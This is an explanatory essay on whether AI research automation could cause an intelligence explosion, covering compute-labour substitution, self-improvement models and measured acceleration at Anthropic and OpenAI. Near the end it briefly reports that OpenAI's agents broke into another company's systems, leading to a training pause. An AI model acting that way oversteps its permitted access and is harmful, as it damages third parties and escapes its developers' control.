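The alien example shows that nobody should assume a limit just above human speed. But AutomatedCorp has far less compute for each hour of research. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100-hours for each hour a researcher works, while AutomatedCorp has one, and part of that is used to run the researcher. To a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a three-month training run would also seem to last more than 12 years. AutomatedCorp's staff would have to learn much more from each experiment or use far smaller ones.

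### How far thinking can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If K is the compute available for research and L is the labour, both measured as multiples of today's amounts, and the two have equal weight, then

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra units of one input are worthless without more of the other, as with pairs of bicycle wheels and frames. As σ rises, the inputs become more interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

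The second column shows the formula's results for 50 times the labour and the same chips. The last two columns show its results for Greenblatt's companies, with the assumed crowding but without the differences in ability.

| σ | 50 times the labour | AutomatedCorp, compared with NormalCorp | SlowCorp, compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the output | 2 times as fast | 78 times slower |
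| 1 | 7 times | 13 times as fast | 12 times slower |
| 2 | 16 times | 47 times as fast | 3 times slower |

SlowCorp's slowdown and AutomatedCorp's speedup match only when the elasticity σ is about 1. At σ = 0.5, SlowCorp does very badly and AutomatedCorp gains less than hoped, which is the combination Greenblatt asked sceptics to explain. So SlowCorp's weakness can't show that AutomatedCorp would be fast. Greenblatt's guesses of 10 and 20 times fit an elasticity of around 1 or slightly more.

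The equal weights also matter, because using them assumes that labour and compute are already in balance. If compute had a weight of 0.1 and labour 0.9, 50 times the labour would give 8.5 times the output even at σ = 0.5.

When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise output only up to a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling is 2 times today's output at σ = 0.5, 16 times at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore rules out endless growth on a fixed stock of chips, but not necessarily a very large burst.

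*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by buying so much more compute that wages become a smaller share of their spending, they are treating compute and labour as substitutes. The companies did this, and the estimate was σ = 2.58.

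A second version of the model used the number of experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models grew so fast that the price of such a test rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not do without the experiments. This version gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

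In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether AI research could produce explosive progress with a fixed supply of chips depends largely on which of these two answers is right. If σ is above 1, it could, as long as the AI workforce grows faster than improvements become harder to find. If σ is below 1, it could only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers would eventually have produced an explosion on their own, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

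The data can't settle the choice. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wages are estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. The figures for research compute are even weaker. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. In the second version, the ratio fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so the data contain no case in which that number changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

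Researchers can also make experiments smaller. If they learn to predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed, but a large staff of fast AI researchers might make improving it one of their first projects.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, with Jared Leibowich and Nikola Jurkovic, asked five researchers at AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. All five expected a shortage of compute for experiments to hold the copies back. They also suggested ways to save compute, such as running smaller tests and watching experiments closely enough to catch mistakes early. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. For 900 times the labour, the formula with equal weights gives 2 times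 the output at σ = 0.5 and 30 times at σ = 1, so the estimates imply an elasticity between 0.5 and 1. The sample is very small, and none of the researchers had seen anything like the situation they were describing.

Companies behave as if compute is scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model at the time, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59% the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

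### From one round of gains to the next

A twentyfold speed-up would be dramatic even if it stayed constant. It would grow only if each round of research produced AI that made the next round faster, even though improvements are getting harder to find. In a 2025 Forethought model that starts with an AI able to do all of AI research, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' worth.

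Two papers from the autumn of 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI that can do only part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure capability on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In their model, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points, the same as doubling the training compute. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double the effective research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so doubling the effort yields about one more doubling of efficiency. At 15% a point, each doubling of efficiency therefore leads to about one more, which is just enough for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself.

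Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has actually raised productivity by about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers any faster. By early 2026, Anthropic's researchers thought AI had made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, and 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, but the gain per point also seems to be rising.

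The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples every year, but they also cite a figure of tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still triples every year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already self-sustaining.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it gets from each chip on those tasks. Older models merge them, which implies that enough first-year students could do better research than one outstanding scientist. In Tadepalli's model, if only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour never grows.

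AI capability appears to be rising fast enough for a self-sustaining loop. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Some of the progress comes from larger training runs, but even excluding that part, capability grows at about three times the rate the loop needs.

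The work AI does per chip has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, slightly faster than research staff, which has grown by about 2.4. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the required threshold of 1. Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 trials. That 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, as Tadepalli stresses, because the ranges are rough and the data come from a period when people did most of the research.

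An "explosion" in this model can also develop slowly, and only returns at the higher end of the estimated range would resemble a hard takeoff. By Tadepalli's formula, cumulative research has to double about 14 times before the growth rate doubles if the return is 1.07, but less than once if the return is 2.2, which is near the top of the range.

Neither calculation quantifies how much the compute needed for experiments would limit research. Tadepalli leaves it out, and Cunningham and colleagues discuss it but give no figure. Both also rely on measurements of efficiency made while training runs were growing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined the innovations behind a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for the rest.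 Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore run out of useful improvements much sooner than the historical trend implies. However, developers looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and they would look for different methods if their stock were fixed.

### When people leave the loop

Serial speed may add little to AI research until people are no longer involved in every project, and then add a great deal. By Amdahl's law, if AI does half of the work and people do the rest at their usual pace, making the AI 50 times as fast only roughly doubles the overall speed. The overall speedup is about 8.5 times if AI does 90% of the work, 34 times if it does 99%, and 50 times if it does all of it.

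Speed could still matter even though it has done little so far. But the arithmetic implies a steep, gradual rise. A sudden jump would happen only if AI took over the last human tasks all at once, or if a company kept people involved long after it could have done without them and then removed them.

In autumn 2026, AI mainly assisted researchers at Anthropic, according to Globaia's summary of an investigation by METR. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". At OpenAI, agents often completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of those successes. The agents did very little high-level planning.

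Choosing what to do next is the part of research that people have kept longest, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of how well AI models do it. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each answer was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The models fell well short on 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, doing better only about 20% of the time.

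The models are much further ahead within a project that people have defined. Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

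If people were no longer involved in the research at all, Anthropic expects that compute and the speed of finding better methods would determine how fast progress goes. Fast AI researchers would then face the bottleneck that Greenblatt's critics point to, and how much their speed helped would again depend on σ.

### Code written and progress made

Anthropic has published more than any other company about how much of its work AI does. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its products and systems, up from a few percent in early 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's later securities filing reported that Claude's share was over 90% in September and that daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter.

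Research needs more than code, and more code isn't always better. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and it makes it worth writing minor programs that nobody would have bothered with before. Reviewing the code has become a bottleneck at the company.

In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much more productive a researcher who used to spend half the day coding would become by producing eight times as much code. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, the researcher becomes 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the range is 2.3 to 2.7. Under the square-root formula, a 45-fold increase in code would raise productivity 6.7-fold, which is more than even Anthropic's staff reported in the spring.

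Staff estimates of how much AI helps them may be too high. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research employees answered a survey, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a wider survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 30% gain a year earlier. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

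Anthropic has also estimated Claude's share of its research directly. The company divided its work on building models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by the time staff spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

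Counts of agent work and experiments don't show how much faster AI research is progressing overall. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had worked less than people did. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had many more chips than in 2025. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

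### The measured acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from comparing the models themselves. METR sent staff to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to examine internal data on test scores, compute and staffing and to interview about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

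| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 (Anthropic's filing) | Over 45 times |
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 (Anthropic) | 8 times |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output with AI (Anthropic) | 4 times |
| Productivity implied by the eightfold increase in code (METR) | 2.3 to 2.9 times |
| Pace of model improvement (METR) | About 2 times |

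METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test and probably the easiest to improve. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help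 its competitors.

Progress also nearly doubled in speed once before, when AI was doing little of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic. METR compared the past year with a period that began in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. But the earlier case is a good reason to treat the 80% as a guess, which is how METR describes it.

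Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a factor of two, which is met if AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic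 has crossed the policy's threshold. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within days of METR's report. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had hardly moved the group's dates. It had added a forecasting method that estimates when AI will speed up programmers enough, assuming the speedup keeps doubling at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

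In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected such a system to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

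A deliberate slowdown is plausible, since OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for about two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into another company's systems. The forecast also depends heavily on one estimate from one company. If the overall speedup is 1.4 times instead of 2, and AI is still responsible for 80% of it, AI's contribution makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That would still be a feedback loop, but at an earlier stage than the forecasters think.
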